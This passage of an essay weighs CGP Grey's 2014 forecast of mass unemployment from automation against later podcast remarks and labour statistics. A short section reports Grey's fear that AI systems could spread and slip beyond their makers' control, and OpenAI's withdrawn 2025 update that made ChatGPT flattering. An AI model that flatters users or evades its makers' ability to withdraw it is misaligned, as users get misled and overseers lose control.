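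In the second, someone described a network of 17 connected places to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and asked for the shortest route between two of them. About half the time, it found the shortest route or one nearly as short. Grey presented this as the travelling salesman problem, in which the route must include every place. That problem is extremely hard to solve for large numbers of places, but finding the shortest route between two points is much easier, and satnavs do it routinely. Grey had better reason to be surprised that a program trained on text could do it at all.

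Grey also said that people could already describe a program in ordinary English and have a model write the code, which put the world close to "computers programming themselves". He was partly describing existing technology, since GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, had been on sale since June. He predicted that language models would take over much more than people expected, and OpenAI's use of agents in its own research is close to what he described.

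The "marionettes" of the title are artists. Grey feared that anyone who had published enough work had supplied the material for a puppet that strangers could make do anything. He had watched a whole *Star Wars* series without noticing that software had produced Darth Vader's voice, but he did not mind, because the actor James Earl Jones had agreed to it. Three years later, the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that software built from a writer's published work could write well and cost very little.

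He also objected that much of an artist's character lies in what they refuse to make, and this objection applied even to artists long dead. Tolkien began a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* but dropped it because he did not want to write an adventure story set after the magic had gone. If a machine writes the sequel anyway, it may spoil the original for the readers who asked for more.

Hurley valued the years of practice behind a painting as much as the painting itself, and saw no comparable skill in typing a description. Some people hoped that writing good descriptions would become the new art, but neither Hurley nor Grey found this convincing. Grey compared it to chess, where for a while a person advised by a computer could beat the best computer. He had always expected the person to become useless eventually, and thought the same would happen to people who write prompts.

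Grey and Hurley disagreed about an invented interview between Steve Jobs and the podcaster Joe Rogan, with both voices generated by AI. Hurley asked who would want it, and said it made him feel safer in his job because his listeners want real conversations between real people. Grey said its quality hardly mattered because it proved such interviews were possible and later versions would improve. Grey was right about the technology: in September 2024, Google released a tool that turns any document into a fluent conversation between two AI hosts. Deezer's figures give some support to Hurley's view of what audiences want.

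### The anniversary episode

In August 2024 Grey said that software, like physical machines, had at first advanced more slowly than he expected, but that two "terrifyingly fast" years had followed. He said he would no longer try to project ten years ahead. In 2014 he had done so by imagining more of what already existed, but he now expected the future to differ in ways he could not specify. A search of news coverage from 2025 and 2026 found no later comment from him on the video, though he may have commented elsewhere.

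Grey had found ChatGPT useful for solving problems but had no interest in its opinions, and he once compared its prose to food without nutrition. That year, Claude, a language model from Anthropic, had become good enough that he asked it for second opinions, including on what he called serious medical matters, and for scenic three-hour drives from wherever he was staying. He still did not think much of its writing. Claude also helped him write small programs, and he thought that people who knew nothing about code would soon be able to do the same. By February 2025 the practice was common enough for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to give it a name, "vibe coding".

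Hurley had moved the other way since 2022 and now expected AI to replace fewer people, partly because it made up answers. When he asked ChatGPT for articles about Apple in 2014, it found real ones but got two characters wrong in every link. He doubted that anyone would fix this soon and thought people would not fully trust a computer that invents things.

The errors have persisted. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists checked about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45%. Despite these errors, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month. Hurley's argument applies better to employers, who are responsible for what their software tells customers, than to individuals who can ignore a bad link.

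Grey agreed that the problem was insoluble and said that mathematicians had proved it. The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, is narrower than he suggested. It shows that every language model must get some questions wrong, but errors could still become rare.

Hurley's other reason was public resistance. He thought Disney could have replaced its animators more easily in January 2023 than in January 2025, because people had since formed moral objections. By then, Hollywood's writers had also won limits on the studios' use of AI through a five-month strike. Hurley shared some of the objections. He was content to have a model check a paragraph he had written, but thought it wrong to generate a work from nothing. He also called it hypocritical for companies to take other people's work as "fair use" and then sell the result.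 In June 2025 an American judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones, and Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

Hurley concluded that AI would end up as a tool that makes people better at what they do. Grey replied that he had never wanted Hurley to be right so much. Grey expected work that AI generated from nothing to become valuable before long, and by 2026 coding agents were producing such work.

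### From jobs to human survival

The 2014 video is about people losing their livelihoods, but by September 2022 Grey was calling AI an existential threat. A month later he said that in the long term he saw the beginning of the end for human beings. In 2024 he said he was in two minds. Part of him expected technology to advance as it always had, only faster. But in what he considered his serious view, he expected a point beyond which planning makes no sense, and he thought most of what might lie beyond it was "extraordinarily bad for the human species".

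People with similar fears often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Grey thinks this comparison is wrong because a bomb is a tool that stays in the factory until someone moves it. He prefers to compare AI to biological weapons, which can escape and then change in ways their makers never planned. This comparison also lets him set aside whether AI is conscious, because a system that acts as if it had goals has the same effect whether or not it experiences anything. Smallpox, for example, does not think, but it spreads and competes for human bodies as though it wanted to.

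The mechanism he has in mind is natural selection. In an earlier video, he described ideas as "thought germs" that spread best when they stick in people's heads, whether or not they are true or good for anyone. He believes people are now creating the same conditions for software. If many AI systems compete for computing power and users, those that are better at persisting and spreading will become more common, even if no one intended it.

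Hurley called this a "fantastic analogy". It is strongest on unintended traits. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model partly according to which answers users marked with a thumbs-up, and unintentionally made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. The analogy is weaker on control, because OpenAI could switch back to the previous version, while no laboratory can do that with an escaped virus. Grey's argument therefore depends on AI systems reaching a point where their makers can no longer withdraw them. He gave no date for that, and had declined to forecast ten years ahead.

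## Jobs and wages since 2014

Grey's central forecast was mass unemployment, worse than the 25% of the Great Depression. When the video came out, unemployment was 6.1%, or 9.6 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014). The rate has since been higher only for about a year during the pandemic. It peaked at 14.8% because businesses had closed, and fell quickly as they reopened.

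| United States | August 2014 | 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 6.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| People aged 25 to 54 with a job | 76.8% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Median weekly full-time pay, third quarter, in 2026 prices | $1,125 | $1,206 | $1,239 |

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as unemployable people might well do. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job includes them in its total and leaves out most students and pensioners. This share rose every year from 2014 to 2018, according to *Annual percentage of 25-54 year-olds employed 1948-2018* (2019). The November 2026 figure in Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) is slightly above the 2019 average.

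Median pay has also risen, but only by about 10% after inflation in 12 years, and most of that gain came before the pandemic. The official medians come from DBnomics for 2014 and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) for later years. In the year to September 2026, average hourly pay rose by 3.0% but prices rose by 3.7%, so pay fell by 0.7% after inflation, according to the Bureau's *Real Earnings* (2026).

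In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. If a million people had given up on work, that would lend Grey some support. But Berger points out that the government adjusted its population estimates in January 2026 without revising the earlier figures. In an experimental official series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000.

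Long-term unemployment is closer to what Grey had in mind. In November, 28% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. The share rose because short-term unemployment fell, while the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more barely changed over the year. So there was no growing group of people whom nobody would hire. Unemployment of 25% would mean more than 40 million Americans out of work, compared with about 7 million now.

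### Six large occupations

National totals can hide large losses in particular jobs. The table compares six of the large occupations that Grey counted in his 45%, using data from the official survey of employers.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2014 | Jobs, May 2024 | Approximate change | Causes besides automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespeople | 4.6 million | 3.8 million | −17% | Shoppers moving online |
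| Cashiers | 3.4 million | 3.1 million | −7% | Customers scanning their own goods |
| General office clerks | 2.9 million | 2.5 million | −13% | Other staff doing their own paperwork; changed job titles |
| Customer service representatives | 2.5 million | 2.7 million | +9% | More online trade |
| Registered nurses | 2.7 million | 3.3 million | +22% | An ageing population |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | +27% | More freight |

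Total employment in the survey grew by about 14% over the decade, so the three shrinking occupations' share of all jobs fell by a larger percentage than the job counts in the table. The survey leaves out self-employed people, including truckers who own their vehicles, and the government changed some of its job categories during the decade.

Truck driving was among the jobs Grey thought most clearly doomed, but it grew the most of the six. Retail supports his prediction better, since a website does part of a shop assistant's job. But online shops also need people to handle the goods, and the number of labourers who move freight and stock by hand rose from 2.4 million to about 3 million.

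Care work added the most jobs. The United States had about 2.1 million home health and personal care aides in 2014 and 4 million in 2024, though some of the increase comes from changes in how jobs are classified. Grey was right to doubt that new occupations would absorb many people, but he did not consider how much an existing occupation could grow.

Full-time employment in office and administrative support fell by about 3% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 13.1 million to 12.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Sales jobs also fell by 3%, while transport and warehouse jobs rose by 3%. These figures come from a household survey and cover only one year, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit the order in which machines have actually improved.

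### Robots and jobs at high risk

To separate the effects of automation from other causes, economists compare places or occupations that had more automation with those that had less. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compares 722 local labour markets in the United States by their exposure to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries were adopting robots in Europe. They used European adoption because an American factory might buy robots for reasons that also affect local jobs, such as a slump in sales.

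Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, even after allowing for the benefits that cheaper goods bring to other areas. Machines can therefore reduce total employment as well as shift jobs from one place to another, which many economists had doubted. But the total loss over the period studied was around 400,000 jobs, in a country with well over 100 million. The effect may also differ between countries. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots.

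For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). They used a later set of risk ratings than Frey and Osborne's. Employment grew by 6% in occupations rated at high risk of automation and by 18% in low-risk ones. The ratings had therefore picked out the occupations with slower growth, but total employment rose in every country. Workers with little education were concentrated in high-risk jobs, yet their employment rate did not fall behind that of other workers, largely because their number fell each year.

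### Language models and missing jobs

Both studies end before language models came into wide use. To study the effects of these models, economists usually rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers from ADP, a company that processes pay for employers. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks.

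Higher interest rates could also explain the decline. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring. The researchers therefore compared exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm at the same time, and the decline remained, even when they left out technology firms. These results rule out as the cause a slump that hits everyone in a firm equally, but not one in which firms cut junior office staff first.

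In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no average effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average. The researchers compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

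The studies disagree partly because they follow different people. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly studied people who already had a job, and an employer that needs less work done can stop hiring long before it cuts anyone's hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at the ages when most people are hired. Their 16% is also a relative figure. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, the gap between the two occupations widens both because programming loses a worker and because nursing gains one, although nobody is out of work. Finally, the Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of office work on their own.

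In late 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This gap, too, comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

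AI is only one possible cause. The decline began a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, too early for many firms to have reorganised around it, and followed an unusual hiring boom. The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs also depends on the old trend continuing. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would amount to just under 1% of the labour force. The pattern is still the best support for Grey's predictions so far, because it appears among the office workers he most wanted to warn.

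Software development shows why a machine can do much of a job without eliminating it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A release also needs people to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the total falls from 100 to 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases, which happens to match the result. Even infinitely fast coding would leave 64 hours of other work. Firms have to automate that work too before they can do without the people, and coding speed is a poor guide to when they will.

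### Are people like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983, 31 years before Grey's video, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were replacing stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million were left.

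Economists object that new technology creates new tasks for people. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Grey's list of old occupations hides much of this new work. Unlike the horses in Grey's comparison, people can retrain. But new tasks help people only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a sufficiently general machine could learn a new task as soon as someone invented it.

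Another objection rests on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be more efficient to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or sort 100 parcels in an hour, and a person can write one report or sort ten parcels. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to sort ten parcels it could have written ten reports, while the person could have written only one. As long as machine time is scarce, a sensible firm has the machine write and the person sort.

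The principle guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but not that the work pays a living wage. If the firm can rent another machine for $5 an hour, and that machine can sort the ten parcels a person sorts in an hour for 50 cents, the firm has no reason to pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Similarly, horses could still pull carts in 1960, but the work no longer covered the cost of their hay. The objection therefore depends on limits on chips and electricity keeping machine time expensive. Restrepo similarly argues in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that human pay would eventually depend on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

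Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on the demand for human company. People go to a bar partly for the hospitality, and they want coaches who motivate them and teachers who inspire them. No machine, however cheap, can satisfy a wish to deal with a person. This seems to me the most durable economic objection, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted that such work could employ everyone in the long run.

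They also expected several human advantages to last at least until 2025, including dexterity, common sense and the ability to set goals and work out how to reach them. They were right that machines would not replace human labour within the decade. Dexterity has held up much better than the mental advantages.

Their remaining objections concern what happens if Grey is right about work. Unlike horses, people can own the machines. Alaska already pays each eligible resident a share of its oil revenue ($1,884 in 2014), and a "robot dividend" could work the same way. But ownership is now so uneven that the poorer half of the population would get very little. People can also vote for redistribution, or revolt if they don't get it. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did, even if none of them would make anyone employable.

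Low unemployment in 2026 is strong evidence against Grey's claim that the machines of 2014 were enough to cause a crisis, but much weaker evidence against his comparison of workers to horses. The number of horses grew for 60 years before 1900, through successive transport revolutions. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled goods to and from the station, so more rail traffic meant more work for horses until motor vehicles took over the short journeys too. Similarly, partial automation can raise the demand for people until machines can do the remaining tasks. Employment figures cannot show how close that point is, so researchers would do better to track which tasks still need a person.

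### Grey's amendment

In the anniversary episode of Cortex, Grey kept his rule that "you should never bet against economics", but he had noticed that changes take longer to reach the real world than he tends to expect. He knew people who still had jobs that he was fairly sure Claude could already do. He now thought that when a machine becomes cheaper and faster than a person, employers only begin to adopt it, and "it takes longer than you think" for the rest to follow.

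Hurley suggested that society might not accept replacing so many workers. Grey thought the reason was more like "civilizational inertia", a tendency to leave alone whatever is working, even when something better exists. On this view, organisations seldom upgrade their old systems, and instead somebody builds a new one from scratch that eventually takes over.

His view has some historical support. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but electricity did not provide half of their mechanical power until about 1920, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Many factories were designed around a central steam engine, and owners got the full benefit of electricity only when they built new ones laid out for separate motors. Even the horse population took about 45 years to fall from its peak to three million.

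The amendment makes Grey's forecast more believable but harder to test, since he did not say how much longer the change would take. It also suggests looking for early signs in job openings, which will fall first if new firms replace old ones instead of old firms replacing their staff. Workers who already have jobs may notice very little at first.
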